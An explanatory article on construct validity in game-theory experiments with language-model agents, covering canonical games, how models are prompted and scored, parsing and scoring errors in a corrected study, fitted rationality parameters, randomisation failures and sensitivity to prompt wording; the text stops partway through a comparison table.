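# Construct validity in game experiments on language-model agents

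## What does an experiment with games on a language model claim to measure?

In psychological testing, construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of a construct, a property such as anxiety or intelligence that nobody can observe directly. The concept has gained a new use now that researchers run economic experiments on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In these experiments, a model plays a game against another model, a simple program or a person. The researchers count its moves and then describe the model as cooperative, fair, trusting or strategically able. Each of these descriptions names a construct inferred from the moves, so it can be wrong even if the researchers counted the moves correctly.

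The games come from behavioural game theory, which studies how people act when their results depend on one another's choices. Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024) reviewed the experiments on models in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* and found that researchers use games to assess both social intelligence and strategic reasoning. Many of these studies use canonical games, which are standard designs with a large published literature.

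### The games

The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or to defect. The usual points are these, with the row player's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does: 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, although both would prefer the 3 points each that they get from cooperating. Researchers often repeat the game for ten rounds with the same partner. If both players know which round is the last, they should defect in it because there is no future cooperation to protect. That removes the reason to cooperate in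 the ninth round, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. In practice, people cooperate part of the time, less as the rounds go by, and defect more often at the end.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) collected published human results for this and other games to compare models with them. The human figures below come from these results, which are called human anchors.

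In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. People give away 28% on average. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount, and the proposer, expecting this, would offer the minimum. Human proposers offer 40% on average, and responders reject 16% of offers. Proposers may offer more than dictators give because they fear rejection, so a high offer in the ultimatum game is ambiguous evidence of generosity.

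The trust game also has two moves. One player sends part of an endowment, the experimenter multiplies that amount (usually by three), and the receiver decides how much to return. Senders send about half of their endowment, and receivers return 37% of the amount available to them. With a multiplier of three, the sender gets back roughly 1.1 points for each point sent.

In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 points a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gives every player 0.4 points, so contributing one point leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off but returns 1.6 points to the group. Each player ends the round with 32 points if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends with 44. People start by contributing about half their points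 and give less over time. In some versions, players can punish others by spending one point for every three they remove.

The 11–20 money-request game is meant to measure how a player reasons about another player's reasoning. Each of two players asks for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A request for 19 wins the bonus against a request for 20, 18 wins it against 19, and so on, so the request roughly measures how many steps ahead a player thinks. When Arad and Rubinstein ran the game with people, the most common request was 17, three steps down from 20.

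Finally, the naming game tests whether a group can settle on a convention. In Bin Tareaf's version, 24 players meet in random pairs, and each proposes a name from a list of ten. Players remember only their last five meetings. He records a convention once 95% of the latest 50 meetings end in a match. Human groups in such experiments always reach a convention, and a committed minority of between 21% and 25% can overturn it.

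### How a model plays

A language model takes in and produces text, so the experimenter has to turn the game into text and the model's answer back into a move. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) gives a clear example.

The researchers wrote the payoff table as rules in plain sentences. They named the two options J and F because a word such as "cooperate" could itself affect the choice. In each round, a program sent the model a prompt containing the rules, the history of earlier rounds and a question about which option to choose. The model had to answer with a single token, the unit of text (often a word or part of one) that a model generates at each step. The program compared the probabilities that the model gave to J and F and recorded the more likely letter as the move. The other player received its own prompt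 for the same game. After both players had moved, the program calculated the points and added the round to both histories for the next prompts. The game lasted ten rounds. The model did not change during play, so its only information about the other player came from the history in its prompt.

Akata and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0, so repeating a prompt adds little. The study gets its breadth from using 144 games with two players and two options, which the models played in 1,224 pairings. The five models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. Their makers have long since replaced all five, so although the article remains a good guide to the method, its scores provide little information about current systems.

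Other researchers use the same loop with different settings. Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, ran 100 simulations of each condition, in which a version of GPT-4 played five rounds. He set the temperature to 1, which allows for much more variation. His prompt told the model to pretend to be a human with certain features and to give a short explanation with each decision. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, ran each condition 30 times and treated the whole run as the unit of analysis, which is sensible because the moves within one game depend on each other.

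Researchers usually summarize a prisoner's dilemma experiment by the cooperation rate, the share of moves in which a player cooperates. Ye and colleagues explicitly use it as their measure of "prosocial tendency". Many interpretations of game results similarly infer a tendency from a rate, but the rate alone cannot justify that inference.

### Three claims from the same moves

Researchers draw three different claims from data of this kind, and the claims need different evidence.

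One claim is that a model can act as a surrogate for human participants in research about people. Guo found that GPT-4, when instructed to show "fairness concern", offered about 40 of 100 dollars in the ultimatum game, close to the human average. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced average human behaviour without any description of individual people in the prompt. It also uses the models to make preregistered predictions for versions of the games that the original human experiments did not include.

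To support a surrogate claim, a model should match people's average behaviour, the spread between individuals, the change over rounds and the response to new conditions. A single matching number is weak support. In Guo's experiment, the model offered only about 30 dollars when "selfishness" replaced "fairness concern" in the prompt, so its agreement with humans depended on which instruction he gave. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models and found a similar limit. In the public goods game, first-round contributions fell within his preset margin around the human value for eight of the eleven models in the comparison, but no model matched the level at which human contributions end. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) treats such experiments as a complement to research on human subjects, since a model's behaviour also reflects its training data, architecture and instructions.

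A different claim is that the model has a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations that share the relevant features. This claim doesn't depend on human data, because a model could have a strong disposition that no group of people shares. The "behavioural signatures" that Akata and colleagues describe are claims of this kind. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the partner got 0. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but after its partner defected once, it never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. Akata and colleagues call this behaviour unforgiving.

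To test whether the wording explained the result, the researchers changed the order of the options, the letters and the currency. Joint cooperation stayed at 10% or less in every combination except two that used coins, which is decent evidence that the wording was not responsible. But GPT-4 began to cooperate again when the prompt included a statement that the other player could make mistakes. People in earlier experiments also became more forgiving after being told this, so the change does not rule out a disposition in GPT-4, but it does mean that "unforgiving" is too broad a name for one. It would be more accurate to say that GPT-4 stopped cooperating after a defection that it had no reason to regard as a mistake.

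The remaining claim is that the model has strategic skill, meaning that it understands the situation and picks the move that best serves its goal. Evidence for this claim has to show that the model knows the rules, can work out the payoffs and changes its play when the payoffs change. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of models in a simulated race to develop AI, used 41 short test questions on topics such as the rules, the payoff of a single stage and the expected payoff. According to the study, if a model fails this test, a difference in its behaviour shows only that its output depends on the prompt, not that the model was optimising anything.

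Results from Akata and colleagues show how hard it is to infer skill from a score. GPT-4 earned 87% of the highest score it could have reached in games of the prisoner's dilemma family, more than any other model in the study. Yet it did not change its behaviour in the last round, when a player who reasoned back from the end would defect regardless of earlier moves. It also did not react to different probabilities that the game would continue. Akata and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 lacked the ability to reason this way. Its high score therefore does not establish that it can reason about future rounds, the skill for which the repeated game is best known.

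They separated explanations more successfully in another game, the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players prefer different options but score nothing unless they choose the same one. People often take turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite against a partner that alternated. To check whether it had failed to notice the pattern, the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move. It predicted correctly from the fifth round on, so it could recognise the pattern, but it started to take turns only when the prompt asked for a prediction before each choice.

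The same behavior can also score well under one of the three claims and badly under another. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma raises a model's score for skill and lowers its score for cooperativeness. Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as both performing well in the game and playing it selfishly. These descriptions are compatible, but the researcher has to say which construct is being tested before the moves can count as a success or a failure.

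### What construct validity adds

Cronbach and Meehl's classic paper, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is supposed to reflect. Construct validation becomes necessary when no single outside measure can settle whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, an employer who uses a test with blocks to predict job performance can check the predictions against actual job performance, but a psychologist who says that a test measures anxiety has no such measure to check against.

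Cronbach and Meehl's main example is to suppose that scores on a test, X, correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support a claim about sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety has to be weighed against other explanations. X might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failure. In that case a financial threat should produce different results from an academic one. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that X also correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. The high correlations are expected if X measures anxiety, and the negligible ones count against ambition.

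They called the set of laws that connects a construct with observations, and with other constructs, its nomological network. The term is heavy but the requirement is practical: a researcher who uses a word such as "cooperative" must say what else should be true of a cooperative player. Otherwise two readers can look at the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts, each with a different meaning in mind. Guo's results show how easily this can happen. He classified the explanations that GPT-4 gave for its moves and found that nearly all cooperation in the first four rounds came with talk of building a reputation, while altruism figured in less than 20% of the cooperative decisions. If "cooperative" means willing to work with others for mutual gain, these moves fit. If it means caring about the other player's result, most of them do not. (The explanations are themselves output from a model,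 so they are only suggestive about what produced the moves.)

Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The same cooperation rate in a prisoner's dilemma might therefore be good evidence of how a model plays ten rounds against a copy of itself but poor evidence of how it would treat a business partner.

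Messick described two general ways in which an interpretation of test scores can fail. The test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, which he called construct underrepresentation. For example, one two-player game with two options samples only a small part of what "cooperativeness" covers. Scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. His examples include response sets (habits such as ticking the same kind of answer whatever the question) and material that some test takers already know. A musician who has played a piece many times will do well on it in a sight-reading exam, but the mark will be a poor measure of sight-reading. Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about canonical games, which may well be in the training data of the models that play them.

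Construct validity is easy to confuse with reliability and external validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent scores. If a model always picks the first option on a list, its score is perfectly reliable but doesn't measure cooperation. Cronbach and Meehl warned against listing consistency figures as evidence of validity without further argument, because their meaning depends on what the theory of the trait predicts. A result has external validity if it holds outside the situation that produced it. A researcher could show convincingly that a model tends to cooperate in small games with points and still have no evidence about how it handles a real negotiation. A result can also have external validity without construct validity, for example if a model picks the first option in every setting where it sees a list.

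*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that experiments for humans assume a subject with a body, beliefs, desires and a continuous sense of self, and asks what it would mean to measure a trait in an AI system at all. Messick partly answers this objection by applying the principles of validity to any consistent behaviour, including that of groups, institutions and objects. A disposition in the sense above requires only stable behaviour under stated conditions, not an inner life. The harder part of the objection remains, because decades of research suggest what else a person who cooperates in an experiment is likely to do, but researchers cannot assume that the same links hold for a language model and have to test them.

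### A worked example: cooperation in 90% of rounds

Suppose a model plays the ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt describes the model as a fair player and lists "cooperate" before "defect". Over 30 runs, the model cooperates in 90% of rounds. At least five explanations would account for this rate.

A model may show a high cooperation rate because it has a cooperative disposition, but it may also be repeating an answer from the literature on the game, following the instruction to be fair, or choosing whichever option is listed first. The program that reads the replies may also inflate the rate. If 80% of the replies are unreadable and the program records each of them as "cooperate", a model that cooperates in only half of its readable replies will show a rate of 90%.

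All five explanations fit the original result equally well, and they predict different results only when the experimenter changes the test. The table gives the cooperation rate that each explanation alone predicts after each of four changes. The payoff change swaps the 3 and the 1, so mutual defection gives both players more than mutual cooperation does.

| Explanation | "Defect" listed first | 3 and 1 exchanged | Instruction to be fair removed | Unreadable replies left out |
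|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative disposition | about 90% | falls | about 90% | about 90% |
| Recalled answer | about 90% | about 90%, if the game still looks familiar | about 90% | about 90% |
| Obedience to the prompt | about 90% | depends on what the model takes "fair" to require | falls | about 90% |
| Preference for the first option | about 10% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Parsing fault | about 90% | high, whatever the readable replies contain | high, for the same reason | 50% |

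The change of payoffs works only if the researcher has defined "cooperative". With the 3 and the 1 exchanged, defection gives both the player and the pair more points, so a player who wants the pair to do well should switch to defecting. A player who cares only about the partner's points should keep cooperating, because cooperation still gives the partner more whatever the partner does. If "cooperative" means caring only about the partner's points, the researcher could not use the test to distinguish a disposition from a recalled answer.

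The rival explanations are all plausible. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) gives prior knowledge of traditional games as a likely reason that models consistently cooperate in them, but does not test this. Guo's results show obedience, since high cooperation lasted only when both players were instructed to be fair. Akata and colleagues left several smaller models out of their main experiments because these chose the first option more than 95% of the time. Parsing was a problem in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which withdrew its whole strategic profile of Kimi K2 because the records did not separate the model's choices from the program's default entries.

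Even a cooperation rate near 100% can fall sharply when the format of the prompt changes. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of cases when its character was described in plain prose, but in only 23.0% when a matched description used another format.

Several explanations can also be true at once, and then the useful question is how much each contributes. Bin Tareaf found one model whose cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points when he swapped the order of the two actions. If the model in the example lost as much, its rate would drop from 90% to 32%, which fits neither a pure preference for the first option (10%) nor a pure disposition (90%). Assume, as a simplification, that in a share *p* of rounds the model takes the first option whatever it is, and that in the other rounds it cooperates at a rate *q*. Then

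*p* + (1 − *p*)*q* = 0.90 with "cooperate" first, and (1 − *p*)*q* = 0.32 with "defect" first.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *p* = 0.58, so *q* is 0.32 / 0.42, or about 0.76. On these assumptions, the order of the list alone determines 58% of the moves, and the model cooperates in about 76% of the remaining rounds. Cronbach and Meehl recommended estimates of this type over a verdict that a test "is valid". The 76% could reflect a disposition to cooperate, a recalled answer or obedience to the prompt, since changing the order of the list would not affect any of the three.

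## Did the model make the choice that was recorded, and was it scored correctly?

A cooperation rate supports a claim about a model only if the model chose the recorded moves and the researcher scored them under the rules the model played by. Errors at this stage are easy to miss because a false record looks like a correct one. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* gives the most detailed account of such errors. In it, Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun correct their earlier paper, which was based on 1,855 games they ran among seven models in February 2026. The earlier paper, released in March, rated the models' strategic abilities and compared their play with equilibrium. After rechecking the raw transcripts, they had to withdraw many of its main findings.

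### Empty answers recorded as moves

Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. Some of the seven models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and this hidden reasoning counts towards the limit. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking usually ran out of tokens before it reached an answer and returned an empty reply. The parser, the program that turns replies into moves, then entered a fixed move that depended on the game, without reporting an error.

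| Game | Move the parser entered | Share of Kimi K2's moves | How the model appeared to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% | Ruthlessly |
| Strategic Claim, a bluffing game | The lowest possible claim | 99.5% | Without ever bluffing |
| Sealed-bid auction | Half of what the item is worth to the bidder | 88.8% | Exactly as in equilibrium |

Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew their profile of Kimi K2 because the parser had supplied 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves when its answers were missing. These substituted moves even won games against cooperative partners. The first version of the paper had credited the model with "strategic defection timing", since it seemed to cooperate in 77% of its early moves in the prisoner's dilemma and in only 5% of its late ones.

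The fault also distorted the average for all seven models. If a share *e* of replies is missing and the parser records each as a defection, then

recorded cooperation rate = (1 − *e*) × cooperation rate among real replies.

In the first two rounds, 5.1% of replies were missing and models cooperated in 94.5% of the rest. Missing replies were counted as not cooperating, so the recorded rate was 89.7%. By rounds 9 and 10, 14.9% were missing and models cooperated in 89.4% of the rest, so the recorded rate was 76.1%. Recorded cooperation therefore fell by almost 14 percentage points, although cooperation among the replies received fell by only about 5. People also cooperate less as this game goes on, so the exaggerated decline looked plausible.

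Models that answered every prompt also received incorrect scores, because wins against opponents whose moves came from the parser raised their ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points, on a scale like the one used in chess. The first version had reported a correlation of −0.95 between these ratings and ratings in a game about predicting a partner's confidence, and interpreted it as a trade-off between adversarial and empathic skill. Only four models had enough valid moves in both games to test this, and across those four the correlation was −0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to 0.85. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect correlation would have a two-sided *p*-value of 2/24, or 0.083. Pechon-Elkins and Chun conclude that their data can neither establish nor refute a trade-off.

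A limit of 1,024 tokens is tight for a reasoning model, and it affects some models more than others. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro reached a valid answer within 1,500 tokens on 59% of a set of graduate-level science questions, while Qwen3.7 Plus did so on only 19%. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), in which 42 of 234 first attempts returned empty replies, calls any allowance below 2,000 tokens unsafe for a reasoning model with a complex prompt. It also recommends detecting empty replies explicitly instead of scoring them as wrong answers.

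Pechon-Elkins and Chun left out missing replies by using a validity mask, which accepts a move only if the same move can be recovered from the raw reply. They also dropped a model from the ratings for a game if fewer than half of its moves passed. This is much better than keeping the invented moves, but it assumes that the missing replies would have resembled the others. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Even with a limit of 16,384 tokens, Qwen3.8 27B failed to finish 285 of 3,024 replies, and nearly all of these came from the versions of the game with more unequal payoffs. Doubling the limit reduced the number of unfinished replies to 7 of 8,648.

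In rounds 9 and 10 of the prisoner's dilemma, the true cooperation rate could be anywhere from 76.1%, if every missing reply had been a defection, to 91.0%, if every one had been a cooperation. For Kimi K2 the range is 78 points wide, so withdrawing its profile was the only reasonable option. Masking the invented moves also can't undo their effect on the other player, who may have stopped cooperating in response to a defection that the model never chose.

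*GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark built on a cooperative bomb-defusal game, also replaces unusable replies, but it uses "do nothing" as the replacement and tells the model on its next turn. This works in games where doing nothing is a legal move. The prisoner's dilemma has no such move, so the experimenter has to ask again or record the answer as missing.

### Scores from a different game

A move that the model did choose can still be scored incorrectly. In Strategic Claim, two players each privately receive a number from 1 to 6 and claim a number at least that high. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim at or above it. A challenger who catches a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, while a challenger who makes a false accusation loses 2 and the accused player gains 2.

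The first version compared the models with a target bluffing rate of 0.340 for players who held a 3 or lower. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had derived this target from a simplified game with different payoffs, in which players were paid the number they claimed. When they solved the game that the models had played, they found an equilibrium with these strategies:

- A player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, each half of the time.
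- A player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, each half of the time.
- A player with a 3 or higher tells the truth.

A claim of 6 shows why nobody gains by deviating from the equilibrium. The probability that a player has a 1 and bluffs by claiming 6 is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, and the probability that a player has a 6 and claims it honestly is 1/6, so one in three claims of 6 is a bluff. Challenging such a claim earns 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 points on average, the same as letting it pass. Players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and players with a 3 never do, so the equilibrium bluffing rate is 2/3 for low numbers and 1/3 across all six numbers.

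By the last two rounds, the recorded bluffing rate for low numbers had drifted to 0.344, and the first version reported convergence to within 4% of its target. The match was a coincidence, because the target was wrong and the parser had supplied claims that looked honest, which lowered the rate from 0.515 among real replies. The recorded rate was also close to 1/3, but that is the equilibrium rate across all numbers and the wrong comparison for players with low ones.

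Agreement with the correct target would not have been enough either. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed with 73% of its low numbers, which is fairly close to 2/3. But it bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, when in equilibrium it should always bluff with the first two and never with the third. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that one fixed bluffing rate per model predicted play in new games at least as well as any of the equilibrium models they tried. (They do not claim that their equilibrium is the only one, so another could in principle fit better.)

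The benchmark for cooperation was wrong for a simpler reason. The first version compared play in the prisoner's dilemma with defection in every round, the equilibrium when both players know which round is last. It described a game of random length with a known maximum, but the program ran 15 rounds every time and the prompt gave only the number of the current round. Players who don't know when a game will end cannot reason back from its last round, and cooperating with a partner who reciprocates can be an equilibrium if they expect the game to continue for long enough. The cooperation rate of 89% to 95% among real replies is therefore no evidence that the models failed to reason strategically.

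Two of the other games also had scoring faults. In a word-matching game, both players always received the same score, so every match was a draw and every model ended with the same rating. In the first version, this was interpreted as a sign that the task was trivially easy. In the game about a partner's confidence, the prompt said that both players would receive a point, but the program gave it to only one. A model that played well by the rules in the prompt could therefore lose points.

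### A reversed result about wording

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested whether the description of Strategic Claim affected bluffing. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each played ten games against themselves under three prompts: the original narrative, a formal description and a bare list of payoffs. In the first version of their paper, they reported no bluffing under the two new prompts and concluded that the change of wording had eliminated it.

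The zeros came from the analysis program. It looked for the models' moves in a part of the log that the new prompts had left out, found nothing, and returned 0 instead of a missing value. The transcripts themselves were almost faultless, with 1,199 valid moves out of 1,200. These are the corrected bluffing rates for players with low numbers:

| Model | Original narrative | Formal description | Payoffs only |
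|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.588 | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.079 | 0.674 | 0.650 |

The new wording did not change Claude Haiku's rate, but it raised GPT-4o-mini's about eightfold, the opposite of the published result. The cause of the increase is still unclear. The new prompts dropped the word "bluff" and the example of bluffing, and added the range of legal claims from the player's own number upwards, which may have drawn attention to the higher claims. A new experiment would have to test these changes one at a time. With ten games per condition, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

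### What a fitted "rationality" parameter measures

Researchers who want to place strategic skill on a scale often fit a logit choice rule, which gives the probability that a player chooses action *a*:

P(*a*) = exp(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*U*(*b*)), with the sum taken over all available actions *b*.

*U*(*a*) is the player's expected payoff from action *a*, and λ (lambda) measures how closely choices follow payoffs. If λ is 0, every action is equally likely. As λ grows, the player chooses the best action more reliably, so economists often call λ a rationality parameter.

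The expected payoffs depend on what the player believes about the opponent. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a logit response to fixed beliefs from a quantal response equilibrium, in which both players follow the logit rule and each one's beliefs match how the other actually plays. Pechon-Elkins and Chun used a preset formula for beliefs, so their λ describes a logit response to fixed beliefs.

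Even with a perfect fit, λ depends on the scale of the payoffs. Suppose one option is worth 2 points more than the other, and a model chooses it 88% of the time. The fitted λ is then about 1, since e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88. Suppose the researcher then multiplies all payoffs by ten, and the model still chooses the better option 88% of the time. The difference is now 20 points, so λ falls to about 0.1.

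Real estimates of λ shift just as much with the payoff scale. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites human values between 4 and 16 for payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, and converts them to between 800 and 3,200 for payoffs of around half a cent. Multiplying λ by a typical payoff difference removes the units, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun also report this product, but it doesn't show whether larger payoffs motivate a model.

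Sampling temperature causes a second problem. Suppose a model answers with a single token and its internal scores for two options differ by 2. At temperature *T*, it samples the higher-scoring option with probability exp(2/*T*) / (exp(2/*T*) + 1). If the payoffs also differ by 2 points, the fitted λ is simply 1/*T*:

| Temperature | Higher-scoring option chosen | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2 |
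| 1 | 88% | 1 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.5 |

The experimenter can therefore make the same model look four times as "rational" by changing the temperature setting. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a model had to infer which of two boxes a ball had come from. Its fitted λ was infinite at temperature 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. Between 0.5 and 1, λ fell by a third, but the simple formula predicts that it would halve, so the formula is only a rough guide. Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected their main data at temperature 1, and their small test of other temperatures was too noisy to separate the two influences.

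In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's prisoner's dilemma results, all six models with usable data received a λ of 0, the value for random choice, even though models that gave real replies cooperated between 85% and 99.5% of the time. The fitting procedure did not allow negative values, so a model that consistently chose the option with the lower calculated payoff got the same λ as one that chose at random. They now treat λ as a summary of how well one formula fits the data and no longer compare it with human estimates.

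### Knowing the odds and playing them

In some games a predictable player loses, so the equilibrium is a mixed strategy, in which players choose at random with particular probabilities. Foster tested six models on a version of matching pennies in which Row wants the two choices to match and Column wants them to differ. The table lists Row's prize first, then Column's, as multiples of a base amount, and *k* is 2, 4 or 8.

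| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, each player's probabilities must leave the other with no better option. Column's prizes are symmetrical, so Row should play Top half of the time whatever *k* is. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row can expect *qk* + (1 − *q*) from Top and *q* + 2(1 − *q*) from Bottom. These are equal when *q* = 1/*k*. Raising Row's prize should therefore change how Column plays but not how Row plays, which most people find counterintuitive. In the human experiment that Foster adapted, 96% of participants playing Row chose Top when *k* was 8.

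Foster asked for each decision in a new conversation and varied the letters and the order of the options across 12 versions of the prompt. Three open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) gave 40 valid replies per version, and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) gave 10 per version. When the models reasoned before answering, they chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time at *k* = 8, almost exactly as often as the human participants did.

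Many of the replies that chose a single action had worked out the equilibrium first. Foster read a random sample of replies, and all 28 from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 calculated the right probabilities and then argued for one action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then added, "But since I have to pick one". Picking one action isn't necessarily a mistake in a single game, because both actions earn the same on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. A fixed choice becomes a disadvantage only if opponents can learn to expect it.

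To test whether the models could randomise, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told them to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%. With reasoning, four of the six always chose the more likely letter when the probabilities were unequal, so when told to choose a letter two-thirds of the time, they chose it every time. *Failure to Mix* (2025) describes the same problem in a task where the correct strategy was to choose one option 40% of the time. A model stated this strategy in all 100 runs, but all five models tested almost never chose that option. Training may be part of the cause. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) finds that alignment, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences, seems to make its choices less random and easier to exploit.

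A model can choose each option with the correct overall frequency without randomising. At *k* = 2, Gemma 4, playing Row, chose the first option on the list in all 1,440 replies, and averaged exactly 50% only because Foster rotated the order. When Foster let the models see their earlier choices in a series of ten 50–50 decisions, all 48 of Gemma 4's series contained exactly five of each letter. Independent coin tosses would produce that split in about 12 of the 48. The model had mostly alternated, so an opponent could have predicted its next choice from the last one.

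Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The average error in following stated probabilities fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, which is about what chance alone would produce. Results in the game were mixed because the models had to decide for themselves whether to randomise. Claude Haiku 5.5 used the tool in nearly every decision, and its rate of choosing Top at *k* = 8 fell from 95% to 55%. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions at *k* = 4 and *k* = 8, and still chose Top 99% of the time at *k* = 8. An opponent who had studied half of the replies could earn roughly 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models.

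A poor score in such a game can therefore mean that a model did not find the equilibrium, could not carry it out, or did not identify a reason to randomise. Researchers need separate tests to distinguish these explanations, and they need to set the temperature above 0.

### Comprehension checks

Many experimenters also ask the model questions about the game to make sure that its moves do not come from a misunderstanding. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, designed such a check for prisoner's dilemma games of 100 rounds with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all of which newer models have since replaced. In three games against an opponent that moved at random, they asked questions of three kinds in every round:

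- **Rules:** for example, the lowest payoff that a player can get in a round, or the payoff for a given pair of moves.
- **History:** which action a player chose in a particular earlier round, and how many points it earned.
- **Current state:** how often a player has chosen an action so far, and its total score.

The models answered most types of question with 80% to 100% accuracy. The check also helped improve the prompt. Llama 2 did badly on running totals when it had to add up the points itself, but was nearly perfect once the prompt included the totals. Without the check, Fontana and colleagues might have mistaken its poor arithmetic for a preference about cooperation.

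Failing such questions is a good reason not to interpret a model's moves. Passing them proves much less, because a model can find a fact in the prompt without using it to decide. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play against an opponent that always defected. It learned to defect within about ten rounds, but when the prompt contained the full history, it soon began to cooperate again, and after round 50 it cooperated every time. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The researchers adopted the ten-round version because they considered defection the only logical response. This is a sensible way to get a working prompt, but it also selects for the strategic behaviour the experiment is meant to measure.

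Comprehension questions can also influence the model's moves, as asking GPT-4 to make a prediction did in the Battle of the Sexes, so it is safer to ask them in a separate conversation.

These questions compare the model's answers with the prompt, which can itself be wrong. Pechon-Elkins and Chun promised a point to both players in their prompt but scored the game differently, so a model that repeated the promise would have passed a test on that rule with a false answer. To catch such errors, researchers have to replay some transcripts by hand and compare the points with the rules in the prompt.

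## Does behaviour change when the game is described differently?

The result of a game experiment may depend on how the prompt describes the game, even if the model chose every recorded move and the program scored each one correctly. In the bluffing game, for example, GPT-4o-mini bluffed about eight times as often after the wording changed. To interpret such a shift, a researcher has to know whether the new wording gave the model anything new to respond to.

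A presentation change alters the layout, order or neutral labels but gives the model the same information, for example by writing the rules as a table instead of sentences or listing "defect" before "cooperate". A content change keeps the payoffs the same but gives the model different information, values, goals or context, for example by telling it that the other player is a friend. A shift in behaviour may be reasonable after a content change, but after a presentation change it cannot be a response to new information about the game.

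Published audits differ on which changes count as "representation" and which count as "design". Ye and colleagues separate the two in a checklist called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations). Bin Tareaf uses the same terms in SILICA, the test suite for his comparison of models with human anchors, but he classifies some changes differently.

| Change | TRAILS | SILICA | In the terms used here |
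|---|---|---|---|
| Character described in a list instead of prose | Representation | Representation | Presentation |
| Actions described in moral terms | Representation | Design | Content |
| Only the latest rounds shown | Listed under both | Design | Content |
| Lower sampling temperature | Design | Design | Neither |

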